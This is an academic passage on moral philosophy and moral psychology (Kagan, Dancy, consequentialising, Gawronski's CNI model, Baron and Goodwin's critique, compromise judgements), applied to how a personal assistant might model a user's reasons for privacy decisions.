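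*Dependence* is the claim that the force of one consideration depends on the others. This affects the model's predictions. Suppose Marta posts a close friend's graduation picture to celebrate with her, but doesn't post an acquaintance's, leaving the acquaintance to announce her own graduation. She also posts a silly picture of an acquaintance, but not a silly picture of a close friend. Let *b* be the model's score for posting the acquaintance's graduation picture, *f* the amount that close friendship adds, and *s* the amount that silliness adds. The model predicts that Marta will post a picture when its total is above zero.

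| | Acquaintance | Close friend |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation picture | Doesn't post: *b* < 0 | Posts: *b* + *f* > 0 |
| Silly picture | Posts: *b* + *s* > 0 | Doesn't post: *b* + *f* + *s* < 0 |

Adding the inequalities for the two cases in which she posts gives 2*b* + *f* + *s* > 0, and adding those for the two in which she doesn't gives 2*b* + *f* + *s* < 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no set of separate scores can reproduce these four ordinary choices.

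The designer could add a fourth quantity for silly pictures of close friends. But ten features make 45 possible pairs, and the designer would have to estimate a weight from Marta's choices for each pair that matters. The designer could instead replace "close friend" with "loyalty", which counts for posting the graduation picture and against posting the silly one. Adding the scores then works again. Donati and colleagues do something similar when they have a designer rate every action separately in each setting. But the designer then decides what loyalty requires in each case, and Marta may disagree.

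### Factors and foundations

Kagan's distinction between factors and foundations shows why a designer who hears Marta mention harm, consent and loyalty can't infer that she is part consequentialist, part deontologist and part virtue ethicist.

*Factors* are the features that make an act right or wrong. In Kagan's example, a woman is drowning and someone could row out to save her. Saving her would be a good result, but the only boat belongs to somebody else, so taking it would violate a property right. If the woman is the rower's wife, he may also have a special obligation to her. These are three factors in one situation, and a person who notices all of them isn't using three theories.

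Kagan groups the factors under four headings:

- the overall goodness of the results;
- general constraints, such as not harming people;
- special obligations, such as those that come from a promise or from being someone's parent;
- options, which permit people to do less than the best when the best would cost them too much.

In the photograph case, the employer's reaction is part of the results, the need for consent is a constraint, and friendship brings a special obligation. An option might matter if Marta earned her living from party pictures. Kagan has no separate heading for virtue, so loyalty appears here as something Marta owes Elena. He also leaves out rights, because people who claim a right may mean a constraint, a special obligation, an option or some combination of these. A questionnaire that asked how much Elena's "right to privacy" mattered would be ambiguous in the same way.

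*Foundations* explain why those factors count. A contractarian thinks the correct rules are those that suitably placed rational bargainers would choose. A rule consequentialist thinks they are the rules that would lead to the best results. Either could tell Marta not to post pictures without consent. In Kagan's terms, a rule consequentialist who refuses to post because Elena hasn't agreed is a deontologist about factors and a consequentialist about foundations, and the two positions are consistent.

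The theories compete over what makes acts right. Consequentialists hold that only results count in their own right, and deontologists hold that other things do too. Hooker's *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action* describes a moral theory as an ultimate answer to "why?". An act-consequentialist answers that morality requires people to produce as much value as possible, while a virtue ethicist answers that moral requirements mirror what a virtuous person would characteristically do.

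Kagan thinks even this overstates the rivalry between virtue ethics and other theories. On his account, virtue theorists are answering a different question, about whether to evaluate acts, rules or character traits first. Someone could evaluate character first and still judge it by its results. He even says that a person could accept utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory together, at least until she works out the details.

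Whether Hooker or Kagan is right about virtue, Marta's three reasons are all factors, and people who disagree completely about foundations could cite the same three. The EXOSOUL ratings are also ratings of factors. Someone who rates norms highly isn't necessarily a deontologist at the foundational level, because a rule consequentialist would give the same rating.

### Everyday moral thought

Most people have never chosen a theoretical foundation for their ethics. Philosophers call the judgements people make before any theorising *common-sense morality*. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, examined its rules at length in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He found them useful as rough guides but vague or conflicting in hard cases, and he argued that utilitarianism could settle the conflicts.

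The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) reports wide agreement among ethicists that common sense is "a bit of a mess". Most people think that a surgeon must not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs, but that the driver of a runaway trolley may turn it away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. A model that added one score for lives saved and another for killing someone would give both acts the same total. Common sense also treats oneself and others differently. Marta may post an embarrassing picture of herself to cheer up her friends, but not one of Elena.

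In 1930, W. D. Ross argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and not harming others, and he did not reduce them to a single principle. Each duty is *prima facie*, meaning it always counts but a more important duty can outweigh it. Suppose Elena goes missing, and the party picture is the most recent one of her. Marta still has a reason not to post it without consent, but the reason to help find Elena is much stronger.

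Ross offered no fixed ranking of duties to settle such conflicts. According to Hooker, pluralists like Ross use judgement to decide which duty wins in each case. Reichert and colleagues' shopping-mall robot adds up fixed ranks, a method that requires more order than Ross thought morality had. Hooker says the main objection to Ross is that a theory that reached equally plausible verdicts from a single principle would be more coherent. That is a reason to prefer such a theory if one exists, but it doesn't show that Marta holds one.

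Hooker thinks that everyday decisions seldom require any of this. He imagines a bystander next to an old woman who is about to step backwards into a pothole. The bystander could warn her, lift her out of the way or do nothing, and it doesn't occur to him to push her in. Lifting her might frighten her, and doing nothing would let her fall, so he warns her. He chooses by comparing the available acts and doesn't need to state a principle.

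Often the relevant differences all favour the same act, as they do when Marta declines to post the party picture. Her choice is then easy to predict but nearly useless as evidence of her reasons. The options she never considers are even less visible. No click records that she didn't send the picture to Elena's employer, because it would not occur to her to send it.

Hooker argues that people have lasting dispositions to respond to such things as rights and welfare, and that a principle could express each disposition even if nobody has that principle in mind. If he is right, Marta's choices might follow a pattern that software could learn even though she couldn't state it.

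### Dancy's holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy doubts that the pattern has to be regular. His position, *particularism*, is that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he bases it on *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

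1. Reasons for belief depend on context. If something looks red to Marta, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. If she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue.
2. Ordinary reasons for action also depend on context. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it. For someone protesting against an intrusive law, it can be a reason to do it.
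3. Moral reasons presumably work in the same way. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, and it would be odd if they had a logic of their own.
4. The same feature can therefore make one act better and another worse, and make no difference to a third.
5. A principle like Ross's requires a feature that always counts in the same direction.
6. Moral thought therefore doesn't depend on a supply of such principles.

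Dancy allows that some reasons might never vary, but he denies that morality needs such reasons. He goes further than Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as apparently a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist only about what a person should do overall.

Suppose the man in the photograph is instead a mayor taking a bribe. He hasn't consented either, but that hardly seems to count against publishing it. His wish to keep it hidden may even be part of the reason to publish.

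When Elena is missing, Ross would say her lack of consent still counts but is outweighed, whereas a particularist could say it doesn't count at all. Marta posts the picture on either view, so we can't tell from her choice which one describes her reasoning. Her later behaviour might be better evidence. If she feels she owes Elena an explanation, the missing consent probably still mattered to her.

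### Would a longer list of principles do?

The natural reply to Dancy is that his examples show only that the principles left out some conditions. The mayor's case is a counterexample to "posting without consent is wrong", but it is consistent with "posting without consent is wrong unless the picture exposes serious wrongdoing in office". The same reply can apply to the drug example, since the full reason to believe that something is red may be that it looks red to someone whose eyesight is working normally.

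Hooker shows how ordinary such repairs are. He asks whether it is disloyal to correct a friend who moderately exaggerates her achievements. Someone might answer that it is disloyal if the exaggeration is only slightly bad, but not if it is very bad. That person has adopted what Hooker calls a compound principle, which has the exception built in.

The reply works against Dancy's examples, because nothing in them rules out a principle long enough to cover them. A more general version relies on supervenience, the idea that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If that is right, a complete enough description of a wrong act gives a principle with no exceptions. But that principle could be so detailed that it never applied to any other act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions are common and that exceptions to exceptions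 are not unusual, so the list of exceptions may keep growing.

For software, the length of the list matters more than whether a complete one exists in principle. A designer can always add a clause to explain Marta's last surprising choice. If every new choice needs a new clause, the list only summarises her past choices and can't be used to predict the next one. If twenty clauses cover her next hundred choices, particularism may still be true of morality, but it makes little difference to how well the assistant works.

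In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity takes a more cautious position, *weak* particularism, on which some considerations count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while other considerations always count the same way. This seems more plausible than either extreme. The fact that Elena would never find out can make a post better or worse, but it is hard to think of a case in which the post's disloyalty counts in its favour. But as Cullity recognises, anyone who accepts some fixed reasons can no longer defend the variable ones by saying that all reasons vary.

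Dancy compares learning morality without principles to learning the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". A competent speaker has learned a range of uses and can understand a new one without relying on a core meaning. Privacy software can similarly work with or without explicit rules. ARIEL applies fixed rules to a person's earlier decisions, while a language model given those decisions in its prompt can extend them to new cases without a stated rule.

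### Consequentialising

Even a full record of what Marta thinks is right and wrong might not show which moral theory she holds. Philosophers can often *consequentialise* a theory by taking whatever makes an act wrong under that theory and counting it as a bad feature of the outcome.

Suppose Marta never posts a picture of someone without their consent, however much good it would do. A consequentialiser can restate her rule as a consequentialist theory by ranking every outcome in which she posts such a picture below every outcome in which she doesn't, and telling her to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. "Outcome" here includes the act itself, so the ranking can take account of how a result came about. The theory then permits and forbids the same acts as her original rule.

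The case is harder if Marta could stop two other people from each posting a picture without consent by posting one herself. If such posts are simply bad, two are worse than one, and she should post. Someone who treats consent as a constraint thinks she shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* makes the same point with broken promises and describes the usual solution, which is to rank outcomes from the agent's own position. On this ranking, Marta has a special responsibility for what she does herself, so she should prefer the outcome in which the two other people break the rule.

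James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have both defended the claim, or something close to it, that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts. Dreier thinks the theory and its counterpart are a single view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Portmore thinks the consequentialist version can be the better theory, because it bases what people should do on what they should prefer.

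This also works for theories other than consequentialism. A philosopher could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Marta's verdicts might therefore fit a consequentialist theory and a Kantian one equally well, and a designer who had only those verdicts would have to guess between the two.

Engineers may not mind, because they can consequentialise for purely practical reasons. Seth Lazar does so to apply decision theory to a non-consequentialist view when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the assistant isn't sure whether Elena has agreed. If posting without consent has a disvalue of 50 and posting has a benefit of 2, the assistant should post only if the chance that she hasn't agreed is below 4%. If the rule is absolute, the disvalue is infinite, so any doubt rules out posting. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* represents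 an absolute ban on lying in this way. Marta doesn't have to think like a consequentialist for the assistant to use this calculation.

### Brown's limits

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that some ethical theories can't be restated in consequentialist form. He defines consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it brings about the best available world, according to exactly one complete ranking of worlds. He then proves that fitting this definition is equivalent to meeting three conditions, and for each condition he finds familiar theories that break it.

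*Agent neutrality* requires that the right choice among the same possible worlds doesn't depend on who is choosing. A strict rule of consent breaks this condition, because if the choice is between a world where only Marta violates the rule and one where only Paolo does, Marta should choose the second and Paolo the first. Ranking worlds from the agent's own position was meant to deal with this, but Brown replies that each person then has a different thing to maximise, so there is no single "good" for everyone to pursue. The disagreement is partly about what counts as consequentialism.

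*No moral dilemmas* requires that in every situation at least one available act is right. Suppose Marta has promised Elena never to post a certain picture and has promised Elena's mother that she will. If breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever Marta does is wrong. A theory that counts an act as right when its outcome is ranked best can't reproduce this result, because a complete ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one best outcome. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas aren't plausible anyway.

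*Dominance* requires that if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one never becomes right while the other is available. Brown's counterexample is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the one worth 100 is still available.

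Donati and colleagues' model allows menu effects, such as preferring an apple to a peach only when a pear is also available. These effects can break dominance too. If a person thinks that only the fruit she takes is right, no single ranking of outcomes fits her choices. The model can therefore represent people whom a consequentialist model, in Brown's sense, can't.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown, arguing that even standard Aristotelian and Kantian theories cannot be consequentialized. If that is right, a theory's verdicts reveal more about it than Dreier supposes. This would still be of limited help in identifying a real person's theory, because their record contains a few dozen verdicts instead of one for every possible case. Many theories will fit that record, and the pairs of choices that could distinguish between them may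 never come up.

### What the categories are good for

Harm, consent and loyalty can be worth distinguishing even if they aren't independent. Temperature and humidity each change the other's effect on how hot a day feels, but forecasters still measure both. Even a particularist needs words for the features that matter in a case before saying how they matter there.

The categories also help to predict what Marta will do when the facts change, which her refusal alone does not. If she was mainly worried about harm, she may well post a version with Elena's face cropped out. If she was mainly concerned about consent, she is more likely to ask Elena. If she refused out of loyalty, cropping the picture may not be enough, because she would still be laughing at a friend behind her back. These predictions are rough, for the reasons in the table of changes, and experiments on how people combine such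 considerations can test them.

Categories also make it easier for Marta to correct the software. If it asks "Elena has now agreed. Do you want to post the picture?" rather than just "Post the picture?", Marta can reply that her decision didn't depend on Elena's agreement.

They give much less support to a label for Marta herself. She might decide about Elena's photograph based on consent, about the thermostat based on consequences, and about whether to visit a difficult uncle out of loyalty. Calling her a deontologist because of the photograph would make the assistant worse at predicting the other two decisions. Kagan presents his own four headings as just one useful way to group factors, and a designer can likewise choose other categories, provided that people can apply them consistently. The profile should record the reason with the decision, in this case that Marta declined to post this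 picture of Elena mainly because Elena hadn't agreed.

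## Experiments on how people combine norms, consequences and character

Experimenters, unlike Marta's phone, can change a case on purpose and see whose answer changes. For a long time they mostly used *sacrificial dilemmas*, such as whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They usually counted a "yes" as utilitarian, because it saves the most lives, and a "no" as deontological, because it obeys the norm against killing.

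We can't sort people into these two camps by their answers alone. *Dissociating the Multiple Psychological Processes in Everyday Moral Decision-Making* explains that people may approve the sacrifice because they care more about the result, because they care less about the norm, or because they tend to accept any action. Suppose Marta, Paolo and their friend Luca all say yes, and a profile records all three as utilitarian. The profile is right only about Marta, who is thinking of the five people. Paolo isn't much troubled by killing, and Luca would divert the trolley even if it threatened only one person, because he can't bear to stand by.

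### The CNI model

Bertram Gawronski and four co-authors tried to separate these explanations in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). They wrote four versions of each dilemma, varying whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms and whether a norm forbids the act or requires it. In one dilemma, the participant is a police officer with a suspect who won't talk. The table gives the share of 201 people in the first study who favoured acting.

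| | Benefits of acting outweigh costs | Costs of acting outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act (torturing the suspect) | Suspected kidnapper of children: 65.7% | Suspected art thief: 16.4% |
| Norm requires the act (stopping a partner's torture) | Suspected art thief: 68.2% | Suspected kidnapper of children: 44.3% |

The top left version is a traditional sacrificial dilemma, in which someone who obeys norms and someone who prefers to do nothing give the same answer. In the bottom row they give different answers, because the norm requires action.

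The model has three parameters: *C* for sensitivity to consequences, *N* for sensitivity to norms and *I* for a general preference for inaction. Each is a probability between 0 and 1, and the model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability *C*, the consequences settle the answer, and the person favours the option that does more good.
2. Otherwise, with probability *N*, the norm settles it.
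3. If neither settles it, the person favours inaction with probability *I* and action with probability 1 − *I*.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, reprint the equations. The probability of favouring action is:

- norm forbids, benefits greater: *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)
- norm forbids, costs greater: (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)
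- norm requires, benefits greater: *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)
- norm requires, costs greater: (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Suppose Marta has *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5. Consequences determine 30% of her answers. The norm determines half of the remaining 70%, or 35%. She splits the last 35% evenly between acting and not acting, at 17.5% each. She therefore favours action in the traditional dilemma 30% + 17.5% = 47.5% of the time.

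Invented values for Paolo and Luca give exactly the same 47.5%.

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Forbids, benefits greater | Forbids, costs greater | Requires, benefits greater | Requires, costs greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| Paolo | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Luca | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

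The traditional dilemma can't tell them apart, but the other three versions can.

This helped explain why, in earlier experiments, people with strong psychopathic traits approved more sacrifices than others did, which made them look unusually devoted to the greater good. In one of the 2017 studies, people low in psychopathy had a *C* of 0.27, an *N* of 0.36 and an *I* of 0.59. For people high in psychopathy, the values were 0.13, 0.00 and 0.53. With these values, the first equation gives approval rates of about 46% and 54%. The second group approved more sacrifices even though they cared less about consequences, because the norm had no effect on their judgments.

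Some participants said whether an act was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. The second question raised the preference for inaction from 0.48 to 0.61 in one study and from 0.44 to 0.58 in another. An assistant that built Marta's profile from a questionnaire about what is acceptable would therefore overestimate how often she would act.

### An additive model in disguise

The lowest of Marta's four percentages is 17.5%, when the norm forbids the act and the costs outweigh the benefits. The percentage rises by 30 points if the benefits outweigh the costs, and by 35 points if the norm requires the act. The CNI model has branching steps, but it is equivalent to an additive score on the scale of probabilities. It has three parameters to explain four percentages, so the data can contradict only its prediction that the consequences make the same difference whether the norm forbids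 the act or requires it.

On average, people's responses fit the model. By 2020, Gawronski and his co-authors had published 23 studies using the original dilemmas, and the model's predictions differed significantly from the data in only two. The researchers consider this close to what chance would produce if the model were correct.

A single *C* for consequences hides how much the results vary between dilemmas. In the torture dilemma, better consequences raised approval by 49 points when the norm forbade the act and by only 24 when it required it. The difference was in the same direction in all eight studies from 2017. Other dilemmas showed the opposite pattern, so the averages across all six dilemmas in the first study were close, at 22 and 19 points. Overall, consequences shifted approval by about 37 points in the torture dilemma but only about 8 in one about killing a patient for his organs.

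### Baron and Goodwin's criticism

The first objection in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) is that a preference for inaction is often a moral rule in its own right. Under "First, do no harm", a doctor must not injure one patient even to help several others, and anyone who followed this rule consistently would seem biased against action. Gawronski and colleagues largely accept this but reply that following norms in general still differs from preferring inaction, because some norms require people to act.

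A related objection is that the two kinds of norm differ in strength. Most people think it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to stop another surgeon from killing one, so researchers can't swap one norm for the other in a dilemma and keep everything else equal. Gawronski and colleagues answer that *I* captures the difference. This preserves the calculation but makes *I* hard to interpret. A person could score high because they are timid or because they think killing is worse than letting die, and an assistant should treat these two cases very differently.

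The most damaging objection is that participants may not see the dilemmas as the experimenters do. In two of the four versions, the norm and the consequences support the same answer. Baron and Goodwin call the opposite answer "perverse", and in the first study people gave it 29% of the time in one version and 32% in the other. They thought misreading a likelier explanation than malice, so they asked 100 people which option in some of the same dilemmas had the better outcome and whether a moral rule supported either.

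One dilemma concerned a ransom for a journalist whom guerrillas had threatened to behead. The experimenters classified 26% of answers to one version and 32% to the other as perverse, but by the participants' own classification only 7% and 4% were. In another dilemma, the only drug that could stop a virus would kill a student, and several participants proposed quarantining her instead. Carelessness also contributed, since people who answered faster gave perverse answers more often.

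In a second experiment with another 100 people, Baron and Goodwin included eight cases in which they meant the norm and the consequences to conflict. The intended correlation between the two was −1, but the correlation between participants' own judgements of them was +0.37. Some of this difference was probably due to what Baron and Goodwin call *belief overkill*, in which people adjust their judgements to fit their choice and so convince themselves that there is no conflict. If so, the EXOSOUL questionnaire has a problem, because its respondents choose first and rate their reasons afterwards. Someone who has decided not to pick the fruit may then rate both the law and the harm to the owner highly, even if only one of them influenced her.

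Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model describes patterns of behaviour, not conscious thoughts. People can conform to a norm without having it in mind, so the test is whether their answers change when the norm does. Gawronski and colleagues checked this for each dilemma, and the ransom case failed. Changing the norm had no significant effect in six of the eight studies and the wrong effect in the other two. The researchers recommended dropping the case, and 23 of their 24 original comparisons between groups gave the same result without it.

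This is a reasonable defence of research on groups, but it is less useful for finding out what motivates Marta. If she would refuse to pay the ransom because paying rewards kidnappers, the model classifies her refusal as a response to consequences, and the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### One set of answers, three descriptions

The parameters also depend on an arbitrary choice of order. The model puts consequences before norms, but Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse order fits any data equally well. Under the reverse order, Marta's same answers give *N* = 0.35 and *C* = 0.46 instead of 0.5 and 0.3. Whether she appears more sensitive to norms or to consequences therefore depends on which order the researcher chooses.

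This also happened with real data. In one of the 2017 studies, women had a *C* of 0.23 and an *N* of 0.40 under the original order, and 0.33 and 0.31 under the reverse. Switching the order usually doesn't affect comparisons between groups, and 21 of 24 were statistically significant under both orders or under neither. But whether one person's *C* is higher than her own *N* depends on the order, and this is the comparison that the designer of a personal profile would be most tempted to display.

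*CAN Algorithm* describes another model, in which norms and consequences act in parallel and the stronger one determines the answer. On that model, moral principles drive 65% of Marta's answers, and norms account for slightly more than half of those. All three descriptions give the same increments of 30 and 35 points, and her answers support only those increments.

Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, concede that the model fits the data "pretty well", but point out that many other models could too. They also describe a case that is hard to misread. A health provider can give everyone a screening test that saves 1,000 lives, or give half its members, chosen at random, a better test that saves 1,100. Suppose half the participants choose equality, half choose to save more lives, and nobody gives a perverse answer, meaning one that goes against both principles. The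 model then sets *C* at 0.5 and *N* at 1, but can't estimate its third parameter, *I*. That estimate depends on perverse answers, and clear dilemmas produce few of them.

### Adding character

Unlike the CNI model, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model includes character. According to this model, people quickly evaluate the person, the act and the outcome, and combine the three into one judgement. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine tested it in *Deciphering moral intuition* (2018) with stories that varied all three.

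In the first story, a man steps on a bloody needle, and his doctor suspects syphilis. He has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her. He either tells her what the doctor said or lies. Two weeks later, either he turns out to be healthy, or he is ill and she has the first symptoms. That makes eight versions, and 525 people rated how acceptable the man's conduct was in each, from 1 to 10.

In a second experiment, 786 people each read one version of that story and one version of a new one, in which a jewel thief hijacks a small aeroplane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the passengers or to keep the jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him, and everyone else on board either lives or dies.

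The table gives the number of points that each change from bad to good added to the rating.

| | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Consequences | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

All three components made a difference in both stories, but the deed mattered most in the syphilis story and the consequences mattered most in the aeroplane story. Dubljević and colleagues conclude that the strength of each component depends on the context. That is true, but five deaths are also far worse than a curable disease, so a model that scores how bad the outcome is might handle both stories without changing any weights. Two stories are too few to show whether the weights change, and they were the only two of the original seven to pass pretesting.

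The effect of each component also depended on the others. In the second experiment, when the couple fell ill, the man's earlier loyalty changed his rating by 3.4 points if he had told the truth but by only 0.06 points if he had lied. In the aeroplane story, calming the thief raised the rating less when everyone survived than when everyone died.

A simple sum can't reproduce such effects, but they may come partly from the rating scale. The disloyal liar scored about 1.9 out of 10, which left little room to rate him lower, and the well-meaning instructor who calmed the thief and saved everyone scored about 9.2. If approval is a sum but the scale stops at 1 and 10, differences will shrink near both ends, which is roughly what happened.

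The interactions also explained little. In the first experiment, the plain sum accounted for 53.3% of the variation between ratings of the different versions, and adding every interaction raised this to 54.3%. In the second, the figure rose from 47.4% to 50.6% for syphilis and from 34.1% to 34.9% for the aeroplane. In Marta's pictures of friends, silliness counts for posting in one case and against it in another, which no sum could reproduce, however the scale was stretched. No component clearly reversed like this in the experiments, but Dubljević and colleagues had chosen changes that almost everyone would call good or bad.

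They also asked the 786 people how much they cared in general about motives, duties and results. Of the 18 ways these preferences could have strengthened or weakened the effect of a component in a story, three were statistically significant. People who cared about results responded more strongly to the deaths on the aeroplane. So did people who cared about duties, although they did not respond more strongly to what the instructor did. A profile that gave acts more weight for everyone who endorses duty would therefore have been no more accurate here.

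### Judging the act or judging the person

When Dubljević and colleagues tested the syphilis story in interviews, several people suspected that the loyal man who lies had been faithful only because he never had the chance to cheat. They used his lie as evidence about his character, whereas the model treats the two as separate factors.

In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (2015), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argue that people want to know whom they can trust, so they judge acts largely for what they reveal about character. An act reveals more when few people would do it and when the circumstances don't explain it. Returning a lost wallet from another country at one's own expense is much stronger evidence of honesty than returning it in front of a police officer.

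The harm an act causes is only loosely related to how people judge the character of the person who did it. In one experiment, people read about a man who finds out that his girlfriend has been unfaithful and beats either her or her cat. They judged beating the woman to be the worse act, but the man who beat the cat to be the worse person. In other research, people judged someone who pocketed a lost wallet immediately to be worse than someone who hesitated before pocketing it, though the owner lost the same amount.

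A sacrifice can have the opposite pattern. People may agree that killing one person to save several is right and still think less of someone who could do it. "How bad was that?" can therefore be about the act or the person's character, and a model with one total score can't represent both judgments if they rank the same two men in opposite orders. Marta might approve of an assistant's calculation and still not want the assistant to make her look like someone who would calculate that way.

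McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* that judging something wrong is a learned skill of sorting, like deciding what belongs in a suitcase. Frequent travellers pack quickly and reliably, even though "things to pack" has no fixed definition and varies with the trip. On this view, a child learns that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong, groups them as "causing harm", and after enough practice has what looks like a principle. The researchers see what people call their values as broad categories of this kind that have become habits.

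Context affects which features matter. In an experiment that McHugh and colleagues describe, people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading about one used when a boat sank than after reading about one worn from use, although they knew the same facts about basketballs in both cases. Similarly, Marta may notice Elena's lack of consent when the picture goes to Elena's colleagues but hardly think of it when the picture goes to Elena's sister.

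They use the account to explain *moral dumbfounding*, in which people insist that an act, typically a harmless but taboo one, is wrong but can't say why. On this account, people often hear others call such acts wrong but rarely hear anyone discuss them, so they become practised at judging the acts wrong without learning to explain why.

The person-centred and categorisation accounts often predict the same judgement, but it is possible to derive some cases where they should differ:

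| Test | Person-centred account | Categorisation account |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads a friend's messages, either at once or after long hesitation | Reading them at once seems worse, because it reveals more about character | No difference, unless people have learned to treat hesitation as relevant |
| One judge has dealt with hundreds of privacy complaints and another with none, and both know the same about the culprit | No reason to expect a difference | The practised judge is faster and more consistent |
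| People explain why a harmless taboo act is wrong | Many can say what it suggests about the person | Many are stuck, because they have practised only the verdict |

These are predictions, not results. The research on hesitation favours the person-centred account in the first test, but a defender of categorisation could reply that people *have* learned to treat haste as a bad sign. A theory that allows any feature to matter in some context is hard to refute unless its supporters say beforehand which features will matter. The second test is better in this respect and also the most useful to a designer. If practice makes judgements consistent, software should predict Marta best in situations she meets every week and be most cautious in new ones.

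### Compromise judgements

Nearly all the dilemmas so far allow only a yes or no answer. *Robots in the moral loop* points out that this format misses finer trade-offs. When two values conflict in real life, people often try to partly satisfy both.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, let people choose a compromise in a moral dilemma. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, describe the task as a repeated dilemma in which sacrificing civilians saves soldiers. Participants could sacrifice no civilians, as many as it took to save the most soldiers, or a number in between, and many chose a number in between.

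A compromise might be a sign of confusion, so Guzmán and colleagues checked whether people chose consistently across the repeated dilemmas. They used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which economists use to test shopping choices. Roughly, someone who picks A when she could have had B fails the test if she elsewhere picks B when she could have had something better than A. The full test also covers longer chains of choices.

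Two cases with invented numbers illustrate this. In the first, 100 civilians and 200 soldiers are in danger, and each civilian sacrificed saves two soldiers. In the second, 200 civilians and 100 soldiers are in danger, and saving each soldier requires sacrificing two civilians.

| | Spared in the first case | Spared in the second case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paolo | 90 civilians, 20 soldiers | 20 civilians, 90 soldiers | Fails |
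| Marta | 50 civilians, 100 soldiers | 100 civilians, 50 soldiers | Passes |

In the first case, Paolo could have spared 20 civilians and 160 soldiers, which is better than what he chose in the second. In the second case, he could have spared 90 civilians and 55 soldiers, which is better than what he chose in the first. If more survivors are always better, no ranking of outcomes fits both choices. Marta's choices don't conflict, because the outcome she chose in each case wasn't available in the other.

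Guzmán and colleagues report that people's judgements satisfied this test. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that people can mix values consistently, because someone who chose at random, or who sided with the soldiers one day and the civilians the next, would probably contradict herself over enough dilemmas.

The result has also caused a dispute about how people reach such judgements. Joshua Greene's *dual-process* theory explains moral judgement through quick emotional responses and slower reasoning. Greene says his theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides and colleagues answer that the theory would have to explain why the compromises are consistent, not just allow them, and they argue that no version of it can.

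Consistent compromises count against the simplest additive score, which gives each life a fixed weight. If a civilian always counts as much as three soldiers, each sacrifice in the first case loses the equivalent of three soldiers to save two, so Marta should sacrifice nobody. If a civilian counts as much as one and a half soldiers, she should sacrifice all 100. With fixed weights, the best choice is always at one extreme or the other, unless the two sides balance exactly and every option is equally good.

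A sum can still work if each extra survivor adds a little less than the one before. For example, adding the logarithm of the number of civilians spared to the logarithm of the number of soldiers spared reproduces Marta's choices in both cases. Her exchange rate between civilians and soldiers then depends on how many of each she has already saved. But passing the test shows only that some score fits her choices, and that score could combine the two values without adding them.

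The dilemma also gave people unusual help by stating the trade-offs explicitly. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* observes that real life has no such explicit system. Marta, for example, isn't told how many laughs she will get for a given amount of embarrassment to Elena. Someone who trades civilians for soldiers consistently may still have no settled rate for trading loyalty against honesty, so the result doesn't rule out internal pluralism.

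### What people face in daily life

In *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues used smartphones to sample ordinary moral events, which an assistant's users are more likely to face than a choice about sacrificing civilians. They contacted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days, and asked whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. About 29% of the 13,240 responses described such an event.

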